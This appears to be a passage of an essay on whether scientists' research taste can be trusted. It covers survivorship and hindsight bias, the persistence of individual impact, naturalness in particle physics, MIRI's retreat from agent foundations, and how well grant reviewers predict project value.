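Learning about taste from successful scientists is also difficult because the unsuccessful ones are hard to find. Jerker Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) analyses the same problem in business. Firms that fail tend to disappear, so people who study existing firms see too few failures. Risky practices can then look helpful even if they make no difference on average.

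Suppose 1,000 cautious researchers each produce work worth 10 points. Another 1,000 follow bold hunches, and 100 of them produce work worth 100 points while the other 900 produce nothing and leave the field. Both groups average 10 points, but a student who looks only at the people still working will conclude that following bold hunches is ten times as good as being cautious.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea in a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support from sceptics. Denrell thought someone would also need these traits "to fail spectacularly". A researcher also needs them to spend ten years on a hopeless problem.

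Hamming partly avoided this mistake, because he also wondered why friends at Bell Labs who worked as hard as he did accomplished less. But those friends had all been good enough to get into Bell Labs, and the biographies he read were presumably of people who had succeeded.

### Hindsight

Successful choices also look more foreseeable afterwards than they were. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in a 1975 paper, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read short descriptions of real events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read which outcome had supposedly happened, and each group was given a different one.

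Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who thought the British had won attached more importance to a sentence saying that British officers had learned caution after "sharp reverses".

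Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. They still gave it 9.2 points more than students who didn't know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures. The successful study repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, and found a fairly substantial effect. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

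The same bias could easily affect how people read the history of science. As a boy, Einstein wondered what a light wave would look like to someone travelling alongside it, and Hamming treats this as an early piece of special relativity. The question looks like a brilliant choice to anyone who knows what it led to. Other children have surely asked odd questions about light, but nobody remembers the ones that didn't lead to a discovery. Olah's advice to learn taste from the history of science therefore works best if the reader can find out what scientists knew when they chose their problems and what else they might have chosen.

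### A lasting difference between scientists

The best evidence that successful scientists differ from others in some lasting way comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. Their model is:

impact of a paper = Q × p

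Each scientist has a number Q that stays the same throughout her career. For each paper, she also draws a new number p, which represents luck, from the same distribution as everyone else.

Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in her sequence of papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. A model with only luck and the number of papers could not explain why some physicists did so much better than others, so the researchers added a third factor, Q.

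In the best fit to the physicists' careers, the variance on a logarithmic scale was 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21), or about 82%, of the variation in impact. A paper one standard deviation luckier than average gets about 2.6 times as many citations. A scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets only about 1.6 times as many, but on every paper.

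Sinatra and colleagues also calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of 823 physicists' careers. For 95.1% of them, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce. This resembles checking what successful people do next, and it is strong evidence against pure luck. The sample leaves out people who quit physics early, so the result may not apply to everyone who starts a research career.

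Later studies have mostly supported the basic pattern but disagree about the details. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) found the same random timing in science, films, music and books, but estimated a much lower share for luck, at 52% to 56% in the scientific fields they discuss individually. The split between luck and Q evidently depends a lot on the data and method.

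The timing of a researcher's biggest success is not always random either. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics for the five years before and after they got tenure, a permanent post. Their most-cited paper tended to come before tenure, when they had most reason to impress a committee. In comparison groups outside the tenure system, it came at a random point. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that researchers' most innovative papers also come earlier than chance would predict.

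*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that a constant Q cannot describe how a scientist's impact changes within her career. In *Scientific elite revisited*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2020) found that Nobel laureates averaged 1.93 hot streaks, typically lasting about five years, while ordinary scientists usually had one. If judgment also comes in streaks, a scientist could easily keep a reputation for taste after her judgment has declined.

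### What the personal factor measures

Q may have little to do with choosing problems. As Sinatra and colleagues describe the model, a scientist picks a project at random and Q is how much she improves on it, so choosing a good problem counts as luck. The mathematics doesn't require this interpretation, because a scientist who always chose projects with twice the potential would appear to have twice the Q. But so would one who chose like everyone else and had better students and equipment. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how far Q depends on things like a scientist's education or institution.

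Reputation could also explain why some scientists have several famous papers, since the first can make people notice the rest. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) simulated 1,000 scientists with no differences in talent, each of whom published 25 papers. They copied many of their citations from earlier papers, and were more likely to copy one if its author already had a lot of citations. In over half the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If every paper had the same chance of being in the top 25, the probability of this would be 0.2%.

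In an earlier paper, *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020), Simkin estimated a correlation of just 0.19 between having a very high Q and winning a Nobel Prize, and concluded that Q reflects marketing more than quality. That seems too harsh, since by Simkin's own estimate 5 of the 25 physicists with the highest Q had won the prize, while 25 physicists picked at random would include about 0.2 winners. But prize committees may also pay attention to reputation.

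Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found a similar pattern among programmers who publish software packages. The timing of a programmer's biggest success was nearly random, but some programmers reliably did better than others. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the share of this persistence in success that comes from lasting differences between programmers as 0.18, 0.35 or 1.00, depending on which half of the data they used and how they handled a gap in it. They decline to call these differences ability, because they also include a programmer's visibility and position.

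The highest reputations may be better deserved than those just below them. According to *Decision making and problem solving in organizations*, Liu and Tsay compared papers' citations with other academics' opinions of them and found the largest mismatch among papers with moderately high success. A well-connected author can get a mediocre paper noticed, but the highest recognition seems to require quality as well.

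None of this isolates taste, because a list of publications reflects both a scientist's choice of projects and their execution. Separating the two would require one person to choose the projects and other people to carry them out. Jaffe and Sherburn did something like this for tactical taste when they gave everyone's proposed experiments to the same coding agent.

### When celebrated scientists choose badly

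Einstein spent much of his last thirty years trying to unite gravity and electromagnetism in a single theory, and never succeeded. He had more experience and a far greater reputation than when he worked on relativity, but neither ensured that he chose a problem he could solve.

Einstein's failure doesn't prove that he chose badly. An important problem can be worth attempting even when success is unlikely, and the persistence that people admire in his work on general relativity looks like stubbornness here. As Denrell told Krakovsky, people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. A fairer criticism relies on what Einstein could have known at the time. By the 1930s other physicists were studying the forces inside the atomic nucleus, and he largely left these forces out of his work.

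Hamming thought that fame spoils scientists' choice of problems, because they stop working on the small problems that grow into great ones. He believed this had happened to Shannon after information theory. Walter Brattain promised on the day of his Nobel Prize that it wouldn't affect him, but within a few weeks he could work only on great problems. Hamming also said that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created, since they were superb before they arrived and only good afterwards.

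But luck would produce the same decline. In the example with equally able researchers, each of the nine stars has at least three breakthroughs in their first ten projects and can expect an average of 0.2 in their next ten. If an institute hired all nine after those first ten projects, it would seem to have caused the decline.

Comparing winners with people who were equally good beforehand helps with this problem. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, after which the winners published less and turned to unfamiliar topics. Nobel laureates also change topics more often than expected. Li and colleagues found that the impact of laureates' papers fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize but recovered by the fourth year, though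 they don't claim that the new topics caused the dip. A drop in papers or citations doesn't show that changing topics was a bad choice, since a mathematician who no longer needs to impress anyone may be right to explore.

Still, a scientist's record is mostly evidence of how well she chooses the kind of problem she has already worked on. If she made her name in another part of machine learning and then moves into alignment, her record is much weaker evidence about her choices there.

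### Reputations in alignment

Nobody could do the breakthrough calculation for alignment, because a breakthrough there would have to make very capable AI safer, and researchers have shown this for few results so far, if any. Alignment researchers' reputations for taste therefore rest largely on their colleagues' esteem. Anyone could calculate Q from their citations, and it might well be stable, but it would measure how reliably other researchers take up their work.

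Esteem still carries some information, because colleagues can tell whether someone's experiments are careful and whether her ideas about today's models hold up. But esteem can also reinforce itself, especially in a small field. When a respected researcher takes up a topic, newcomers follow her and cite her papers, and the topic's growth then looks like proof that she saw its promise early. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, could have grown just as fast if its founders had chosen the wrong problem.

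## Beauty as a guide in theoretical physics

In particle physics, unlike in alignment, experiments eventually tested a shared taste. For decades many leading theorists preferred theories that met certain standards of beauty, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, to reveal many new particles. Physicists used it to find the Higgs boson in 2012, but they have found none of the other particles these theorists expected. The theorists had also written down much of the reasoning behind their taste, so the results tested their stated reasons too.

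### Dirac's equations

Paul Dirac was the best-known defender of beauty in physics. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that fitted both quantum mechanics and special relativity. It accounted for the electron's spin, which physicists had been adding as a separate assumption, but it also seemed to require a particle with positive charge. Dirac first hoped this was the proton. In 1931 he instead predicted a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, and Carl Anderson found it the next year.

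In *Scientific American* in 1963, Dirac wrote that it is more important for equations to be beautiful than to fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who found a relativistic equation for the electron, got wrong answers for hydrogen, and published a cruder equation that fitted better. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the first equation, because the mismatch arose only from leaving out spin. This view is more sensible than it sounds, since a good new theory can easily disagree with an experiment over some missing detail. But bad theories disagree with experiments too, and Dirac's advice doesn't help distinguish them from good ones.

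Dirac's own taste also misled him. From the late 1940s, physicists dealt with infinities in the quantum theory of light and electrons by subtracting them. Dirac found this ugly and never accepted it, although the theory's predictions match experiments extraordinarily well. He also noticed that some enormous ratios in physics are similar in size, and proposed on that basis that gravity weakens as the universe ages. Nobody has found any sign that it does. Few people remember the beautiful equations that failed, so stories about beautiful equations have the same problem that Denrell described in business.

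### A theory too pretty to be wrong

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed the simplest grand unified theory, which treats the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces as aspects of a single force. It arranged the known particles neatly and explained why the proton's charge exactly balances the electron's. It also implied that protons decay. An average proton would last far longer than the age of the universe, but a big enough tank of water contains so many protons that a few should decay every year. Experimenters built such tanks underground, watched them for flashes of light, and saw no decays. By the mid-1980s they had ruled out the simplest version.

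This answer was fairly quick and clear. Many theorists kept the idea of unification and turned to more elaborate versions in which protons last longer.

### Naturalness and the Higgs mass

*Screams for Explanation* (Hossenfelder, 2018) describes naturalness, the standard of beauty that mattered most at the LHC. Physicists call a theory natural if its basic unitless numbers are not much larger or smaller than 1. They are also suspicious when two huge numbers almost cancel, just as most people would suspect a connection if two strangers' bank balances ran to millions and differed by one cent.

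The Higgs field gives other elementary particles their mass, and its behaviour depends on a number that physicists write as μ². Peskin (2025), in *What is the Hierarchy Problem?*, gives its observed value as about −(100 GeV)², or −10,000 GeV². (A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. A proton has a mass of about 1 GeV, and 1,000 GeV make 1 TeV.) In quantum theory this number is the sum of a starting value and contributions from other particles. The largest contribution comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle:

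−(3y² / 8π²) × Λ²

Here y is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, which is close to 1, and Λ is the energy up to which the present theory holds. The contribution is therefore about −0.038 × Λ². If we ignore the smaller terms, the starting value has to make up the difference.

| Λ | Top quark's contribution (GeV²) | Starting value needed (GeV²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TeV | −38,000 | 28,000 |
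| 2 TeV | −152,000 | 142,000 |
| 10 TeV | −3,800,000 | 3,790,000 |
| 10¹³ TeV | −3.8 × 10³⁰ | 3.8 × 10³⁰, matching to about 26 digits |

The last row uses the upper end of the range that *Naturally Speaking* (2008) gives for the very heavy particles in grand unified theories. A match to 26 digits involves no contradiction, and physicists can choose a starting value that produces it. But most of them wanted to know why the two numbers were so close.

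Supersymmetry offered an explanation in which every known particle has a partner, and the contributions of the two cancel. If partners had the same masses as the known particles, physicists would have found them long ago, so they must be heavier. The cancellation is then incomplete, and the remainder is roughly what the formula gives with the partner's mass in place of Λ. To keep the remainder small, the top quark's partner should weigh no more than about 1 TeV. Peskin says rival explanations allowed somewhat heavier new particles, at 1 to 3 TeV.

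So a feeling that a coincidence needed explaining had led to a numerical prediction that the LHC could test. *Cosmological Relaxation of Higgs Mass Before and After LHC and Naturalness* (2019) calls this problem the main motivation, if not the only one, for expecting new physics at the LHC.

### What the searches have found

By the end of the LHC's second run in 2018, the CMS collaboration had looked for supersymmetry in nearly every way its detector allowed, according to *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025). Neither CMS nor its sister experiment ATLAS has found a partner particle. *Shortcomings of the squark simplified model* (2026) puts the lower limit on the mass of squarks, the partners of quarks, at 1.8 TeV if the gluino, the partner of the gluon, is too heavy to matter. If the gluino is two or three times as heavy as the squarks, the limit rises to between 2.6 and 2.8 TeV. These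 limits apply if the lightest partner has no mass, and are weaker otherwise.

Greco (2026) notes in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* that naturalness favoured light gluinos and light partners for the heaviest quarks in particular. The limits on the top quark's partner are lower than those on other squarks, and *Search for direct pair production of top squarks in pp collisions* (2026) shows that ATLAS is still looking for it.

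Supersymmetry could still be true if the partners are heavier. If the top quark's partner weighed 2 TeV, its contribution would leave a remainder about 15 times the observed value (second row of the table). More careful calculations usually make this worse, but the coincidence required is still tiny compared with one of 26 digits. Even so, Peskin reports that most particle physicists now think the expected particles don't exist.

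### Hossenfelder's objections and the replies

Sabine Hossenfelder's book *Lost in Math* (2018) argues that a taste for beauty led physicists astray. In her paper from the same year, she points out that people who call the cancellation unlikely are already assuming which values were likely. We can say how unusual our solar system is because astronomers have observed many others, but we have only one set of physical laws. It is circular to assume that numbers near 1 are typical and then conclude that other numbers are suspicious.

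Her best example is from astronomy. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should seem to shift over the year, but early astronomers saw no shift. For the Earth to be moving, the stars had to be absurdly far away, and critics counted this against the idea. They assumed that the distances between stars should resemble the distances between planets, but the stars really are that far away.

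She also examines the record of naturalness. Physicists usually cite three successes, but in two of them they noticed the problem only after someone had found the particle that solved it. The third led to the prediction of the charm quark, the only prediction she knows of that was made this way. She also counts three failures, including the Higgs mass. Naturalness had helped justify experiments costing billions of dollars.

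*Lost in Math?* (2019), a review of Hossenfelder's book, replies that naturalness is a cluster of ideas, including that the basic numbers of physics should have some explanation and that their values should be typical. Hossenfelder's argument about probability is strong against typicality but much weaker against the wish for an explanation.

Peskin's defence rests on that wish. In current theory, physicists insert μ² by hand, and nothing explains why it is negative. Its negative value allows the Higgs field to give particles mass. Physicists found a mechanism for similar changes in magnets and superconductors, and Peskin expects one here too, involving new particles. He is unimpressed by theorists who now say they never really predicted anything at the LHC, and says "we ought to own the reasoning" behind the prediction.

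This defence is reasonable but weaker than the original argument, because wanting a mechanism gives less idea of how heavy the new particles should be. Peskin acknowledges that physicists still need a quantitative argument that about ten times the LHC's collision energy would be enough. A collider with that energy is still out of reach and would cost about $10 billion.

Other physicists are divided. Gian Giudice, once a strong advocate of naturalness, wrote *The Dawn of the Post-Naturalness Era* in 2017. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) maintains that the Higgs mass would still need explaining even if colliders ruled out the favoured solutions. *Deriving Ontological Statements from the Unnatural Higgs Mass* (2024) calls explaining the Higgs mass a pseudo-problem. The LHC did not find the expected particles where most theorists had looked for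 them, but this doesn't show whether the expectation was foolish, since a reasonable expectation can turn out to be wrong.

### Beauty as a record of past success

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists get such tastes from their successful theories, whose features they come to find beautiful. When a theory works, the community gives its features more weight in judging the next one. For example, astronomers long preferred circular orbits. Kepler's ellipses went against this taste but fitted the planets' motions better, and later astronomers got used to them. In McAllister's view, a scientific revolution happens when scientists accept a theory that works even though it breaks with their taste.

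Supersymmetry fits this account well. Theories built on symmetries had been very successful in the 1960s and 1970s, and supersymmetry added another symmetry. In *Natural Philosophy versus Philosophy of Naturalness* (2020), a theorist describes getting hooked on it because of two predictions that came true. It had suggested a very heavy top quark when everybody "knew" the top was only about as heavy as the bottom quark, and it had predicted the right value for a number that describes how two of the forces mix. The theorist had good reason to like the theory, but later decided that the Higgs problem it was famous for solving was not urgent.

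Dirac's dislike of subtracting infinities is harder to fit into McAllister's account, since the method's decades of success never changed his mind. But McAllister is describing communities, and younger physicists who grew up with the method mostly stopped minding it. The account is still hard to test, because someone would have to show that the change in taste followed the successes.

If McAllister is right, taste is a rough summary of what has worked. It should be useful when new problems resemble old ones. When they don't, it should mislead researchers without feeling any different to them.

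### When to trust an expert's intuition

Two psychologists who had started from opposite attitudes to experts, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, tried in 2009 to settle when professional intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, and Klein had studied firefighters and other people who decide well under pressure. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions:

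- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, whether or not the expert can name them.
- The expert must have had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before a blood test showed it. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers who asked them about particular cases identified the signs, including some that weren't in the medical literature. People who pick individual stocks don't meet the first condition, because any reliable public cue would already have changed the price.

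Confidence can't replace these conditions, because people who lack skill can feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals may be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. They cite a list of professions with real expertise that includes physicists, but this doesn't mean physicists are expert at everything they do.

Until the 1970s, particle physicists could learn fairly well which ideas were promising, because experiments often showed within a few years whether an idea was wrong. Peskin lists several experimental surprises from that period, such as the evidence that protons contain smaller particles. After that, experiments mostly confirmed the existing theory, with neutrino masses the main exception. Someone who started work on supersymmetry in 1985 had to wait until the 2010s for results from the LHC.

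The feedback also became less clear. Hossenfelder describes how, after experimenters ruled out the axion, a particle proposed to explain another unnatural number, theorists changed the theory to make the particle harder to detect. They also repeatedly lowered the expected signal from one popular kind of dark matter to keep it below what experiments had excluded. Such revisions can be legitimate, but a theorist who can always make them may never learn that her original judgment was bad.

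It is also doubtful that naturalness was a reliable cue. Hossenfelder lists three successes and three failures, which is very little to learn from. A chess master, by comparison, learns to recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Particle theorists had plenty of practice at calculating and at finding contradictions in a theory, and their intuitions about both were probably excellent. They had far less practice at judging which coincidences needed an explanation.

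### Why MIRI moved away from technical research

Agent foundations researchers are in a similar position. They can check whether a theorem is true, but a proof doesn't show whether the theorem describes the AI systems people will build. They get slow feedback on their judgment of which theorems matter, as with strategic taste generally.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work in the field. MIRI (2024) recounts that it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020. In the second programme, MIRI tried to find a new basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of training neural networks. It kept most of this work private.

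MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that this project had "largely failed". He meant that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was flawed. After about three years, the people who knew the project best couldn't tell whether they had chosen the wrong problem.

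MIRI's agent foundations team carried on until June 2024, when MIRI announced that its members were leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now mostly tries to persuade governments and the public to halt the race to superintelligence, and MIRI (2025) mentions only a little continuing alignment research.

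So MIRI gave up mainly because it thought time was running out, not because an experiment had shown its theories were wrong. Its estimate of the time left was a judgment that is hard to check. One person at MIRI dissented in the 2024 strategy update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser said the agent foundations team had seemed "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency. This is evidence that other researchers valued the work, as physicists valued supersymmetry, but it doesn't show that the ideas will make AI safer.

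Secrecy probably made things worse. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secret research seemed to him to go significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets.

In 2026 Demski and several former colleagues resumed this work at Resolution, a new nonprofit with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says the work probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers efforts to delay superintelligence a higher priority. Resolution plans to use experiments as well as proofs to screen out false progress, because its proofs will be about simplified theories. It also warns that mistakes are very hard to catch in work that relies on research taste.

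### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists knew roughly what a partner particle would look like in a detector, and most of them changed their expectations when none appeared. Agent foundations has no agreed test like this, so its researchers have even less reason than the physicists did to trust a shared sense of what is deep.

The comparison is also awkward for people who want researchers to state their reasons. Naturalness was a stated principle, with formulas and published estimates of how heavy the new particles could be, so its failure is not a failure of tacit taste alone. Hossenfelder notes that in 1995 Anderson and Castano, in one of the first papers to measure naturalness, said plainly that their choice of probabilities was partly arbitrary, but she says later papers stopped discussing the point. Writing an assumption down evidently doesn't guarantee that people will keep questioning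 it. Still, because the reasoning was written down, Hossenfelder could say exactly where she thought it failed, and LHC results could count against a definite prediction.

Alignment researchers have one advantage over physicists. Physicists cannot choose the laws of nature, but people design AI systems and could in principle build one to fit a theory they understand, as MIRI hoped to do in 2017. This helps only if the companies building the most capable systems adopt the design, and they may not wait for it. Physicists can wait decades for a larger collider and still learn whether supersymmetry is true, but a theory of alignment has to be ready before the systems it is meant for.

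## How well reviewers predict the value of a proposed project

If alignment researchers have to state a case for their projects, someone has to judge it. Grant panels routinely judge written cases, and several teams have compared the panels' scores with what the projects later produced. Much of the best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research.

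### From a proposal to a score

A researcher who wants an R01, the NIH's main grant for a single research project, submits a written proposal to a panel of scientists. Up to three of them typically read it closely and give it a preliminary score, now from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel rejects nearly half of the proposals without discussion. It discusses the rest at a meeting, and then every member scores them anonymously. The NIH averages each proposal's scores and turns the average into a percentile, which ranks the proposal against others the panel reviewed. Lower percentiles are better.

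During the period the main studies cover, NIH institutes generally funded proposals in order of percentile, best first, until the money ran out. By 2016 they seldom funded proposals beyond the 20th percentile, and some institutes stopped around the 10th.

### Two analyses of the same grants

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published an analysis of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. They counted the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants that the same panel scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, citations, grants, experience and institution. If panels had only rewarded impressive CVs, their scores should have predicted little about these outcomes after the adjustments.

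The scores still predicted a fair amount about a project's output. A score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers among the most-cited 1%, and 14% fewer patents.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because applications with worse scores were by then rarely funded. When one grant is drawn at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible,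 334 produced no citations.

These results are more compatible than they sound, because a score can predict an average difference and still be nearly useless for judging a single grant. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, each percentile point corresponded to about 9.6 citations, so ten points corresponded to about 96. In Li and Agha's data, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 96 is hard to see in any one case. A funder that makes thousands of grants can still benefit from such a weak signal, but an applicant who narrowly misses the cut-off may well have been unlucky.

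### What funded projects can't show

A narrow range of scores can also hide a real correlation. Suppose a panel scored eight proposals and we could find out how valuable each would be.

| Panel's score (8 is best) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later value | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

Across all eight projects, the correlation between score and value is 0.76. If the panel funds the four with the best scores, an outsider who studies only those four will find a correlation of exactly zero, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Yet those four are the best the panel could have chosen, since each is worth more than any project it rejected.

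Range restriction explains part of the disagreement about the NIH. Fang and colleagues left out the quarter of grants with the worst scores, which would tend to weaken the correlation. But Li and Agha also studied only funded grants, and they found that scores predicted citations especially well among the very best percentiles. Most of the disagreement seems to arise because the researchers asked different questions, one about average differences and the other about telling individual grants apart.

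Neither analysis includes rejected proposals, so the panels may be much better at keeping out weak projects than either suggests. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound proposals from seriously flawed ones, but argue that they can't rank the good ones. That ranking determines which proposals get funded when there is only enough money for the top 10 percent.

### How much reviewers agree

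Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 25 real proposals in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed a proposal than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

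Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but didn't bring different panels into agreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes four mock panels and measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Agreement within a panel after a meeting is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

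Researchers usually measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. Pier and colleagues estimated a reliability of zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14. But all 25 of their proposals had won funding, so range restriction applies here too. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined 2,076 NIH proposals of every quality. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top two thirds of these proposals, their estimate for one reviewer fell to zero. Reviewers therefore agree reasonably well across the full range of proposals, but hardly at all when the weaker ones are excluded.

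*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found similar numbers in a much larger sample of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score. Even the funder with the most reliable reviews would have needed eight reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

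Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists in a proposal's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice real difficulties that informed people can disagree about, or funders may send them the hardest proposals. Either way, a funder who sends an agent foundations proposal to three experts shouldn't expect a clear verdict. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers being generally harsher than others, so training reviewers to use the scale the same way would probably not help much.

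### The limit that disagreement sets

Scores that depend heavily on the reviewer can't predict much. If validity means the correlation between the scores and the projects' real value, then:

validity ≤ √reliability

Random error in reviewers' scores is unrelated to a project's value, so it limits how well the scores can predict that value. The average score of three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.61, so its correlation with the project's value can't exceed √0.61, or about 0.78.

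The validity would reach 0.78 only if the reviewers' shared opinion were perfectly correct. If that opinion has a correlation of 0.5 with real value, the validity is 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39. Using six reviewers would double the work and raise the reliability to about 0.76, but it would raise the validity only to about 0.43. Extra reviews from language models would take less work, but they would face the same limit if the models made the same mistakes as the panel.

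Agreement among reviewers is necessary for good prediction but doesn't guarantee it. A panel of particle theorists in 2005 would probably have agreed that supersymmetry was promising. Alignment reviewers may agree with each other more or less than biologists do, but their agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

### Following rejected work

We usually can't know how a rejected proposal would have turned out. An American economic stimulus law created a partial exception by letting the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 grants that had missed the cut-off. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these grants and 458 that had met it. However, the 165 grants were also shorter and smaller, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two groups were equally good.

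Wang wanted to test the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer advance a proposal the rest of the panel would turn down. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a rule since 2017. The rationale is that one enthusiastic reviewer may see value that is lost when scores are averaged, which is very close to the case for trusting taste. Wang's own study follows 10,625 papers that a leading AI conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. It uses papers rather than grant proposals because rejected papers are finished work and can still be cited.

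Wang found that if the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores would have beaten choosing those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer by 7.75 percentile points of later citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Choosing papers with one enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as choosing at random. Choosing by average score did better than random, so panels' scores carried some information about later citations even among rejected papers.

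This counts against the idea that a strong minority opinion is usually a sign of hidden quality. It is a weaker test of golden tickets themselves, because a reviewer gives up nothing by giving a high score. A reviewer with only one ticket might save it for a paper she has thought hard about.

People who can overrule a review panel have sometimes chosen well. About 1% of the grants Li and Agha studied had percentiles worse than 50, and NIH staff had presumably funded them for special reasons. These grants did better than their scores implied. Wang also describes a study of ARPA-E, an American energy research agency where programme directors choose projects themselves. The directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. The directors had read the reviews, though, so they were adding their own judgment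 to written reasons and criticism.

Panels may also favour conventional work. Wang cites a review of 105 studies, which found that grant review predicts later performance weakly at best and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative research. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* found no link between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding in Novo Nordisk Foundation data that included unsuccessful applications. Applicants whose earlier work had more citations were more likely to be funded. If alignment needs unusual ideas, a panel that gives no credit for novelty could be a serious problem.

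### Drawing lots

If reviewers can recognise good proposals but can't rank them, a funder could stop asking for rankings. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and letting the NIH choose among these at random or by its own priorities. Wang cites an Australian study that supports this. The researchers simulated different selections of reviewers and found that 59% of 620 funded grants would have gone unfunded in some of the simulations.

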